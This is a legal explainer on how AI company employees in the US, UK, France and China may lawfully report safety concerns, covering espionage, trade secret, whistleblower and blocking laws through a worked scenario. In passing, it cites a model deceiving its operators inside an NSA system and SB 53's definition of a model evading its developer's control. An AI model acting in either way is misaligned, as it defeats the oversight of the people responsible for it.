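An inspector general investigates misconduct within a federal agency. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee of an intelligence agency or its contractor can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general does not find the concern credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee can go to the committees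 directly, after giving notice and following instructions on how to protect classified information.

An AI company engineer with a security clearance can use the channel for reporting an "urgent concern" if the company works for an intelligence agency. Since 2018, the law has also forbidden retaliation against contractors' employees who use the channel, which it did not do when Snowden left. But an urgent concern must involve the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. That may include a model deceiving its operators inside an NSA system, but it would not include a company's failure to carry out a risk evaluation required in Europe.

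A broader law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who tell an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials about a breach of law related to a defense contract, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. AI safety concerns fit well in the danger category. However, the law excludes work for intelligence agencies, and it does not allow an employee to email a classified file to a congressional office. Even section 798's express exemption for disclosures to congressional committees applies only when a committee has lawfully demanded the information.

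The government's new testing program may leave a gap between these laws. A company that voluntarily lets the NSA test its model has not necessarily signed a procurement contract, so its staff may not count as a contractor's employees. A researcher there could still lawfully bring a classified test result to the NSA's inspector general, and the trade secret immunity should cover her because the inspector general is a federal official. But she might have no protection if her employer fired her for it.

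The independence of these channels is also open to question. President Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. In 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, the intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Congress eventually received the complaint, which led to Trump's impeachment.

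### Do these laws silence legitimate warnings?

Critics of the Espionage Act argue that it makes no distinction between warning the public and betraying the country. A jury decides whether the defendant disclosed the information, but does not weigh the harm against the value of what the public learned. Critics also say agencies classify too much, so a person may risk prison for disclosing a fact that should never have been secret. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, raised concerns about waste and surveillance with his superiors, a Pentagon inspector general's inquiry and congressional staff before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. He pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor after their case collapsed, but by then he had lost his career.

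The government replies that a single employee cannot know everything that makes a document sensitive. She may not realize that a dull paragraph reveals how an agency obtained its information, and a disclosure cannot be undone. The government also argues that if juries could acquit on public interest grounds, each trial would become an argument about secrets, and it might have to reveal more of them to win. It adds that inspectors general and Congress are safer places to complain.

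The reply is strongest when an employee wants to send a whole file. A classified hacking test might show a hostile intelligence service where a model is useful, and few engineers could judge which lines are safe to disclose. The reply is weaker when the reporting channels do not fit the problem, for example when a danger involves a breach of European law but has nothing to do with an American contract or intelligence program. It is weaker still when the agency that receives the complaint wants to keep using the model. A cleared researcher in that position may have nobody to tell who is both allowed to hear her concern and able to act on it.

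### If item B contains classified results

Suppose item B, the internal test report, includes two pages on which the NSA scored the model's hacking ability. The researcher received the report lawfully through her job. If she knows those pages are classified and uploads the report to the AI Office's inbox, she has probably violated section 793(d). She could also realistically be charged under section 794. A prosecutor would say she had reason to believe the scores would help a foreign government, since they show what a leading American model can do to computer networks. She could answer that the office would use the report only to make a company obey the law, but that argument is dangerous under *Gorin*. European whistleblower law would not protect her, or even her colleague in Berlin, for disclosing classified pages.

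She should not rely on deleting the two pages, because other parts of the report may repeat or imply the results, and an employee has no authority to declare the rest unclassified. A government reviewer could do so, but she would have to reveal what she plans to send. Removing pages would be much safer if the company had prepared a separate version without government material.

Even in this version of the case, these laws do not cover Item A, the statement that the company released the model without the risk evaluation. The missing evaluation is a fact about the company that she knows independently of the NSA. Her warning would fall under these laws if she made it more alarming by adding even one detail such as the model's score or the fact that it crossed the classified threshold.

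Items C and D, the code and the weights, are usually commercial secrets, not classified information. A version trained on classified military data would be different, because its weights might reproduce that data. The AI Office would have little use for a system built only for the military, since the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defense or national security.

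## What can the employer do, and who protects the employee?

An American AI company can usually legally punish an employee for writing to a foreign regulator. It can dismiss her, sue her for breaching a confidentiality agreement, or stop her from selling her shares, all without a prosecutor's involvement or proof that she stole a trade secret. American law restricts all three actions when she reports to an American authority, but few of those restrictions clearly apply when she sends the same report to a regulator in Brussels or London.

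### Dismissal, secrecy and shares

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. If a company learns that an employee has reported a safety concern to the EU's AI Office, it can fire her the same day unless a rule protects her. If she is on an H-1B work visa, she then normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country.

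A confidentiality agreement (nondisclosure agreement, or NDA) usually covers far more than trade secrets. It may forbid an employee to disclose anything she learned at work that is not public. Disclosing Item A in the worked example, the statement about the missing evaluation, would probably breach such an agreement even though the item is probably not a trade secret. The company can seek damages and a court order to stop the disclosure. The trade secret immunity is not a direct defense to these contract claims because it does not mention contracts.

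A non-disparagement agreement forbids even true criticism based on public facts. Companies often ask departing employees to sign one in return for severance pay. Labor law sets some limits. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide from an AI advocacy group, describes *McLaren Macomb*, in which the National Labor Relations Board ruled against a Michigan hospital that had put broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. But the ruling protects employees' right to discuss their working conditions, which may not include a missing model evaluation.

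Many employment contracts also require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case with no jury and a very limited right to appeal. The public may never hear of the dispute. California tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court held in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023) that federal arbitration law overrides the ban.

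Equity may give the employer its most effective leverage. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar units, which an employee earns over several years ("vesting"). Dismissal stops the vesting. Some agreements also let the company cancel or buy back units that have already vested, and a private company can decide who may take part in the share sales it arranges for employees. The company can use these powers without going to court, so an employee who objects must bring the case, pay for it and wait for the outcome.

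### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it built more capable systems. OpenAI asked him to sign a departure agreement with a non-disparagement clause. He refused, even though he stood to lose vested equity worth nearly $2 million, most of his family's wealth.

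The terms became public in May 2024. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, they would have barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, even if they disclosed nothing confidential. OpenAI apologised within days. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, and it released most former employees from the clause. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

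On 4 June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
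- to let staff discuss risks openly, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The letter did not limit "regulators" to American ones. The following month, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements.

OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit paperwork, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic, which had also used such clauses in some severance agreements, said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Later that year it added a similar commitment to its safety policy.

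These changes help an employee who wants to criticise her company, but much less if she wants to report abroad, because dropping a non-disparagement clause leaves the confidentiality agreement in force. The changes were also voluntary, and LawAI points out that the law that let OpenAI apply this pressure did not change when the company apologised.

### What California protects

Five main laws could protect an AI employee who reports. Each limits who may report, what about, and to whom.

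| Law | Who has protection | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers who work on serious safety risks | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | California's attorney general, a federal authority, certain people in the company |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | Employees | A breach of federal, state or local law | A government or law enforcement agency, certain people in the company |
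| Labor Law 740 (New York) | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | A breach of federal, state or local law, or a specific danger to the public | A supervisor, or a federal, state or local body |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Staff of public companies and of their contractors | Certain kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor |
| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | People who report to the SEC | A breach of securities law | The SEC |

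The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is the only one of these laws written for AI. It defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this to include anyone who works on information security, or only a few people on the safety team. The definition excludes contractors, who often do safety testing. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the bill's late amendments, and Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises those amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

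A covered employee can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law, but the threshold is high. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. LawAI worries that few employees can calculate such a risk, and notes that a danger likely to kill 49 people would not qualify.

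A breach of SB 53 itself is easier to report. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows her company skipped a test it promised in its framework can report that without estimating how many people might die.

SB 53 gives a covered employee a strong case if the company retaliates. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask for her legal fees and for an early court order, which stays in force during an appeal. LawAI puts the state's own penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

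A report to a foreign authority doesn't qualify for protection under SB 53. The law does not define "federal authority", but a California court would almost certainly take it to mean an American one. A report to the attorney general may not reach regulators in Brussels either, because SB 53 only provides for passing it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which could matter to staff on military projects.

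Labor Code 1102.5 leaves more room to argue that a foreign regulator counts. As quoted in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026), it covers disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying which government. But the information must disclose a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The section therefore does not cover an employee who tells the AI Office only about a breach of the EU's AI Act, even if the office counts as a government agency.

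She might be better protected if she tells the office that the same conduct also breaks SB 53. Her report would then fit the literal wording, because she would have told a government agency about a breach of a state statute. No reported decision appears to accept this argument, and a judge could easily conclude that California's legislature meant agencies able to enforce American law. The argument is worth preserving for a lawsuit but is too uncertain to justify sending the report.

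Section 1102.5 also has an exception for employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a test report full of secret methods would weaken her case further. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception. SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, whereas section 1102.5 forbids only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that does so. LawAI warns that similar wording in an early draft of SB 53 might not have covered individually negotiated agreements.

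### What New York protects

New York's general whistleblower law covers more people and more dangers than California's. *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, the New York State Senate's text of Labor Law 740, extends protection to former employees and individual contractors. They may report anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor, unless the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably believes the supervisor would destroy evidence. Retaliation includes threatening to report her or her family to the immigration authorities.

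However, the law defines a "public body" as a federal, state or local one, and limits "law, rule or regulation" in the same way. An engineer in New York who writes to the AI Security Institute in London has no protection for that letter. She is protected for raising the danger with her supervisor beforehand, and if the company fires her for that conversation, she can sue within two years and ask for her job back.

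New York's AI statute, the RAISE Act, adds no protection. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to their company or the state attorney general. The March 2026 amendments removed it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot sue under the Act. But once the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, breaching it will violate state law, so employees will be able to report breaches under Labor Law 740.

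New York still invites AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James asked them to do so through an anonymous portal, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James said her office could act on fraud, hacking and breaches of data security law, including some violations of federal law. In November the office created a unit to protect New Yorkers from AI harms, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

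Any worker with relevant inside knowledge could respond to the appeal, including a researcher in California, and the trade secret immunity should cover her confidential report of a suspected violation. That gives her a second American authority to approach if California's does nothing. Her job protection would probably have to come from California's section 1102.5, since SB 53 names only California's attorney general.

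### What federal securities law protects

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, has not passed, according to Phillips & Cohen's *Whistleblowers and AI*. In the meantime, securities law provides some protection, because a company that misleads investors about its safety work may be committing fraud.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly traded shares, such as Google's parent Alphabet. It also covers a private developer's employees once the company goes public. An employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation. LawAI recommends one of the Act's provisions as a model for AI laws. Under that provision, no agreement can waive the employee's rights, and the company cannot use an arbitration clause signed before the dispute to keep her out of court.

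Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect a report to a foreign regulator, because it covers outside reports only if they go to a federal agency or a member or committee of Congress. The report must also concern one of the kinds of American violation that the law lists. William Villanueva, who worked for the Colombian affiliate of an oil services group, lost his job after telling managers about what he saw as a scheme to avoid Colombian taxes. In *Villanueva v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled against him because he had reported a breach of Colombian law rather than a listed violation. An AI employee who complains only of a breach of the AI Act has the same problem, even if she complains to her own manager.

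The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money, including double back pay. It also awards whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties when their tip leads to sanctions of at least $1 million. A fine from the AI Office would not count toward an award. Courts have limited the Act's protection against retaliation in two ways that matter here.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), vice president Paul Somers had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, who fired him before he told the SEC. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. A report made only to Brussels doesn't meet that definition either. An employee who wants this protection must write to the SEC before the company retaliates. The SEC may in some circumstances share what she sends with foreign authorities.

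*Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014) concerned a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens in China who had complained internally about suspected bribery in China and North Korea. A federal appeals court held that the retaliation provision did not apply outside the United States and that Siemens's New York share listing did not change this. The decision does not affect the researcher in San Francisco, who would be employed and dismissed in the United States. It probably means that the provision does not protect a colleague employed in London, even one who reports to the SEC first.

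SEC Rule 21F-17, by contrast, restrains the company even if nobody has reported anything. It forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that barred witnesses in internal investigations from discussing the investigations without the legal department's permission, although the SEC knew of no one the form had silenced. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements with its clients.

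The rule also applies to private companies. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says in *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* that the SEC program may cover a private company if it has filed a Form D, the notice of a securities sale exempt from full registration. An employee could report, for example, a gap between what an AI company says in public and what its staff know.

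Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC. A company can comply by adding a sentence that permits reports to American agencies, while still forbidding its staff to speak to anyone in Europe. An employee therefore has reason to read the exceptions in her agreement closely. If they permit reports to "any government agency", without the word "federal" or a list of American bodies, she can argue that the company has permitted reports to foreign agencies.

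### When will a court refuse to enforce a secrecy agreement?

American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract when enforcement would harm the public. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that judges often follow, a term is unenforceable if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Courts have applied this rule to agreements that would hide wrongdoing from the authorities. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), for example, a federal appeals court barred a drug company from using settlement agreements to stop employees talking to the agency that investigates workplace discrimination.

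An employee's protection depends on how much she took as well as whom she told. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, copied documents and gave information to federal regulators. When the bank sued him, a judge refused in 2017 to throw out his public policy defense, and gave weight to whether he had reasonable grounds for taking each kind of document. Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of files from her employer, a defense contractor, before accusing it of defrauding the government. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California enforced her confidentiality agreement. It said that even if it recognised an exception for whistleblowers, the exception would not cover copying on that scale.

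All three cases involved American authorities enforcing American law, and it is uncertain whether a foreign public interest counts. Courts look for public policy mainly in domestic legislation. A California employee who sues for wrongful dismissal on public policy grounds must likewise point to a policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, and the courts have taken that to mean American ones.

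An employee dismissed for objecting to misconduct abroad can have a claim if an American law forbids that conduct. In *D'Agostino v. Johnson & Johnson* (1993), a man who worked in Switzerland said his employer had dismissed him for objecting to bribery there. New Jersey's highest court allowed him to rely on New Jersey law, partly because Congress had made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. No equivalent American statute forbids breaking the AI Act.

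The researcher's best argument may come from section 1782 of title 28, a federal law that lets American courts help people gather evidence for foreign tribunals. Under the same section, nothing in that chapter prevents a person in the United States from voluntarily giving a statement or document for use in a foreign tribunal's proceeding. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court treated the European Commission as a tribunal under this section when the Commission decides competition cases. The AI Office is now part of the Commission. The researcher could argue that Congress does not object to people in the United States volunteering evidence to the Commission, so a contract that forbids it deserves little weight.

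The argument has a serious weakness. Section 1782 provides only that one chapter of federal law does not prevent a person from giving evidence. It does not create a right to do so, and a confidentiality agreement is a separate obstacle. The company would also argue that no proceeding existed when she wrote. Even so, a judge who dislikes letting a contract hide a safety breach could cite section 1782 as a reason to give the foreign interest some weight.

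Few employees will ever test these arguments. LawAI notes that an agreement can deter a whistleblower even when a court might refuse to enforce it, because she cannot know in advance what the court would decide. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* similarly argues that few workers can afford to risk their livelihoods and that California's law gives them no adequate way to recover what they lose.

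### What the San Francisco researcher should expect

If the researcher sends item A to the AI Office and the company finds out, it can probably dismiss her lawfully. Damages for a one-sentence statement would probably be small, as they would be in a trade secret suit. Losing her unvested shares would therefore probably cost her more than any judgment.

She would be much safer if she told California's attorney general first. If the company promised the missing risk evaluation in its published framework, it also broke SB 53 by releasing the model without it. Any employee may report that breach to the state, and if she works on safety, she also has the stronger protections of a covered employee. If the company misled investors about its testing, sending a copy of her report to the SEC would add Dodd-Frank's protection.

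A report to the state does not make a second report to Brussels safe. The company could say that it would have dismissed her for the message to Brussels even if she had never contacted the attorney general. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is easier if her agreement forbids foreign disclosures and it has dismissed others for leaks. If she wrote to Brussels anonymously and the company did not know, it could not have dismissed her for that. But if the company discovered the message during her lawsuit, it could use the message to argue against giving her the job back and to limit her compensation for lost pay. The Supreme Court allowed this use of evidence found after a dismissal in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), and California's courts have a similar rule.

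Sending item B, the internal test report, would make each of these problems worse. The company could point to a copied document as well as a statement, and she would need a reason for every page, as Erhart did. Sending only the list of tests and dates would reduce this risk too. If she sent items C and D, the code and the weights, a court would probably enforce the agreement against her because, as in *Cafasso*, she would have taken far more than she needed to prove the breach. The company could also present her dismissal as an ordinary response to a serious leak, even if she had reported the missing evaluation to the attorney general a week earlier.

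## What do other countries forbid their AI employees to disclose?

Britain, France and China also restrict what people may tell foreign authorities, and none of them has a general exception for reporting a danger abroad. Suppose engineers in Paris, London and Beijing have the same complaint as the researcher in San Francisco. Each works for a local AI company that released a powerful model in the EU without the risk evaluation that the AI Act requires, and each has access to the same four items, from a plain statement of the breach (A) to the model's weights (D). The Paris engineer can almost certainly send the EU AI Office what it needs. The London engineer probably can too, but writing to a regulator in Berlin or California would be riskier for her. The Beijing engineer could go to prison for reporting the breach abroad.

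### London: trade secrets and the "foreign power condition"

The main danger in London is section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023* (2023), which makes it a crime to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret in certain circumstances. A prosecutor must prove that:

- the information was a trade secret
- the engineer had no authority to disclose it
- she knew she had no authority, or ought reasonably to have known it from other things she knew
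- her conduct met the "foreign power condition"

The maximum sentence is 14 years. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the disclosure harmed Britain or the company. The definition of a trade secret is also slightly wider than the American one, because it includes information that the company did not protect but could reasonably be expected to protect.

Under section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023*, a person can meet the foreign power condition in two ways. She meets it if she acts for or on behalf of a foreign power and knows, or ought to know, that she is doing so. This covers conduct that a foreign power instigates, directs, pays for or agrees to, and conduct in collaboration with one. She also meets it if she intends her conduct to benefit a foreign power, even if that power doesn't know about her.

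An unsolicited report could meet the condition only in the second way. Jonathan Hall, the barrister who reviews these laws for Parliament, points out in *State Threats Legislation in 2024* (2025) that the Act does not limit the word "benefit", so a small benefit may be enough. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2023) to the Act add that a person meets the condition if she acts knowing that her conduct will benefit a foreign power. On that reading, a wish to protect the public would not help the employee. She could reply that the notes are not law and dispute the meaning of "benefit", as she would under the American economic espionage statute. No British court is known to have settled the question either.

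If the regulator writes back to ask for the full test report and she agrees to send it, the prosecutor can argue that she acted in collaboration with a foreign power, and he no longer has to prove what she intended.

### Is an allied regulator a "foreign power"?

A national regulator in an allied country is almost certainly a foreign power under the British Act. The definition includes any "agency or authority of a foreign government", and Hall notes that the Act treats friendly and hostile states alike by design. The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* (2025), which concerns a separate part of the Act, gives industry regulators as an example of such an agency.

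The definition of a foreign power also covers the governments of a federal country's constituent territories. An AI employee in London who reports to California's attorney general is therefore reporting to part of a foreign power, even though the attorney general is one of the few people to whom an American AI employee can safely report.

The EU AI Office is probably not a foreign power. The Home Office guidance says that the EU is not one and gives the European Commission, which the office is part of, as an example. The registration scheme uses the same basic definition as the criminal offences, under section 83 of the *National Security Act 2023*. But Hall thinks that one part of the definition, about authorities that administer an area abroad, could in principle cover the EU. A court would not have to follow the guidance or Hall. The guidance also warns that EU member states are foreign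 powers, so a prosecutor might argue that the engineer meant to benefit the national governments that the office shares information with. That argument seems weak if she wrote only to the office about a rule that only the EU enforces.

The guidance can mislead readers about Ireland. The registration scheme exempts Ireland, but the trade secrets offence exempts only certain Irish political parties, so an Irish regulator still counts as a foreign power for that offence.

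The State Threats Bill of 2026 adds another way to commit these offences. Its official notes, published by the UK Parliament, describe a "designated body condition" that works like the foreign power condition. Ministers seem very unlikely to designate an allied regulator.

### Protected information, and the lack of a defence

A more serious British offence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, covers "protected information". This is information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be, to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. An ordinary company password does not make a file protected information, because the company uses it to protect itself. But unpublished results from a government test of the company's model could easily qualify, even if nobody has formally classified them.

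For this offence, the prosecutor must also prove that the engineer had a purpose that she knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. In *Chandler v DPP* (1964), a case about protesters who tried to ground aircraft at a military base, the House of Lords held that the government's policy determines what those interests are, so she could not argue in her defence that Britain is safer when people know about dangerous models.

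Neither offence has a public interest defence, and Hall describes defences in the Act as "largely absent". The separate offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service has some, including one for lawyers carrying on legal activity, but the trade secrets offence has none. The engineer might argue that whistleblowing law entitled her to disclose the secret, since a contract cannot forbid a protected disclosure. But the Public Interest Disclosure Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so her argument is circular.

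An employee's main safeguard is that the attorney general must approve any prosecution. Hall says that prosecutors have generally used similar discretion well in terrorism cases, but that such discretion is limited comfort to someone who wants to know whether her conduct is legal. No whistleblower is publicly known to have faced charges under section 2.

The *Explanatory Notes* show what the government had in mind. In one example, an employee gives a secret about sensitive artificial intelligence technology to someone working to obtain the company's secrets for a foreign power, and both commit an offence. A regulator investigating a missing test is doing something quite different, but sending it item C, the training code, would resemble the example much more than sending item A would. Item A is probably not a trade secret in Britain either.

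Leaving Britain would not necessarily protect an employee from liability, because the offence covers conduct anywhere in the world if a British person or company has possession or control of the secret. A London company's employee in California who sends its code to a foreign government could therefore break both British and American law.

### Paris: the blocking statute

France has a blocking statute, a law that forbids giving certain business information to foreign authorities. The version before the Sénat (1968) covered only information about maritime transport. Parliament extended it to economic, commercial and technical information through the *Projet de loi relatif à la communication de documents et renseignements* (Sénat, 1980). The law now contains two prohibitions that could matter to an AI employee.

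Article 1 forbids giving foreign public authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information whose disclosure could harm French sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order. The Préfecture du Territoire de Belfort, a local office of the French state, warns companies that a foreign authority may ask for such information directly or through auditors and monitors. The ban applies to French citizens, people who usually live in France and staff of companies established there, wherever they disclose the information. The law does not clearly define how sensitive information must be for the ban to apply.

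Article 1 bis, as quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Regain d'intérêt pour la loi dite de blocage*, forbids anyone to request, seek or communicate the same kinds of information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings. It applies even when there is no risk of harm to France. It could cover a report meant to start a foreign investigation, although the engineer could argue that no proceedings existed when she wrote it. Alain Bocquet, a member of the National Assembly, complained in *Question écrite n° 112179* that the law also hindered French employees who wanted to sue a foreign parent company in its own country.

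Under either article, a prosecutor must show that the person acted deliberately, as French law requires for most crimes, but not that she meant to harm France. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or a fine of €90,000 for a company. The British and American penalties are far heavier.

Prosecutors rarely use the blocking statute. In the one well-known conviction, France's highest criminal court in 2007 upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had tried to obtain information from a former director of a French insurer for use in American litigation. American judges often cite this rare enforcement when they order French companies to produce documents despite the statute. To make companies take the law more seriously, the French government has since 2022 required anyone who receives a foreign request covered by the statute to notify the state's economic security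 service, known as SISSE. An engineer who volunteers a report has received no request, but she might have to notify SISSE if a foreign regulator sends her follow-up questions.

### Is a report to the EU AI Office "foreign" in France?

The EU AI Office is almost certainly not a foreign authority under either French prohibition. The EU's powers come from treaties that France has ratified, and both prohibitions make an exception for treaties. The AI Act is also directly part of French law, so anyone who breaches it breaks the law in France. French whistleblower law lists the competent EU bodies among the authorities to which a person may report, which removes most of the remaining doubt. No court appears to have decided whether the AI Office is foreign, but a prosecutor who claimed it was would have to argue that French law forbids a report it expressly permits.

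Because Britain has left the EU, its AI Security Institute is foreign to both France and the EU. Article 1 applies if the Paris engineer sends it information that could harm essential French interests. Item A is unlikely to do that, but the code or weights of a leading French model might, because the government treats AI as strategically important. Article 1 bis is less of a problem, since the Institute does not conduct enforcement proceedings.

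French law has a public interest defence in Article 122-9 of the Criminal Code. A whistleblower who reveals a legally protected secret is not criminally liable if the disclosure was necessary and proportionate and she followed the reporting rules. It is not settled whether information covered by the blocking statute counts as such a secret. The reporting rules provide for reports to French and EU authorities, so the defence is strongest for an engineer who reports to them, though she has little need of it there. A private letter to authorities in London does not follow the rules, so the defence would not cover it.

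Article 411-6 of the French Criminal Code sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for giving a foreign power or foreign organisation information whose use or disclosure could damage the nation's "fundamental interests", which include essential parts of its scientific and economic potential. A warning about a missing evaluation falls far short of this crime, but disclosing the weights of a model built for the French military could qualify.

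### Beijing: data, state secrets and commercial secrets

An engineer in Beijing whose company falls under the EU AI Act has reason to report safety concerns to EU regulators, but China's Data Security Law of 2021 probably forbids her to send them documents. Under Article 36, organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities.

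The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so the test report, the code and the weights all qualify, even if they are not secret. The law does not define a law enforcement body, but an office that can investigate and fine companies probably is one. The UK's AI Security Institute can do neither, so Article 36 may not cover a report to it.

Officials can impose penalties without proving intent, although Chinese administrative law generally spares a person who proves she was not at fault. Fines start at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and can reach 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. Responsible staff face lower fines when the company itself breaks the rule. The engineer could argue that Article 36 does not cover item A because a sentence she writes from memory is not data stored in China, but the sentence could still expose her to a criminal charge.

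Article 111 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to unlawfully supply state secrets or "intelligence" to any organisation or person outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, with less in minor cases and up to life in serious ones. A court can impose the death penalty if the harm to the state is especially grave. China's highest court defined "intelligence" in 2001 as unpublished matters that concern national security and interests. A person can be guilty of supplying an unmarked document if she knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests. Prosecutors don't have to show that she wanted to harm China.

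This makes even item A dangerous in China. Officials could treat an unpublished safety failure at a leading AI company as a matter of national interest, and Chinese state secrets law expressly covers science and technology. An employee may also have no way to learn in advance what is secret, because the secrecy authorities can assess after an arrest whether information is secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist, helped his employer buy a commercial database about Chinese oil wells. According to his supporters, the authorities classified it only after the sale. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison.

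Since March 2021, Article 219-1 has punished anyone who steals, buys or unlawfully provides commercial secrets for an institution, organisation or person outside China. The maximum sentence is five years, or 15 in serious cases. Ordinary trade secret theft is a crime in China only if the circumstances are serious, but the basic offence under Article 219-1 has no such threshold. The foreign recipient can be a government, a competitor or a newspaper. The article would clearly cover items C and D, and most of item B.

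None of these laws has an exception for reporting a danger to foreign authorities. The Data Security Law gives everyone the right to report violations of it to the Chinese authorities, who must keep the reporter's identity confidential. That does not help an employee reporting that her company broke a European rule.

An AI employee in China may be unable to leave the country before she reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon after that some staff at the AI company DeepSeek had been told they could not travel abroad freely, and that its parent company held some employees' passports. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the restrictions may not cover ordinary engineers. But China's state secrets law requires people with access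 to state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and restrictions can continue after they leave the job.

### How the laws compare

The table compares the main prohibitions with the American crime of economic espionage.

| Law | What it protects | Who counts as a foreign recipient | What intent is needed | Public interest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831 | Trade secrets | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Intending or knowing that the act will benefit one | None, but immunity for confidential reports to American officials and attorneys |
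| UK: National Security Act, section 2 | Trade secrets | Any foreign government or its agencies; probably not the EU | Knew or ought to have known that she had no authority, and acted for a foreign power or meant to benefit one | None |
| France: blocking statute, Article 1 | Business and technical information that could harm essential French interests | Foreign public authorities; almost certainly not EU bodies | Deliberate disclosure | Possibly, but mainly for reports to French and EU authorities |
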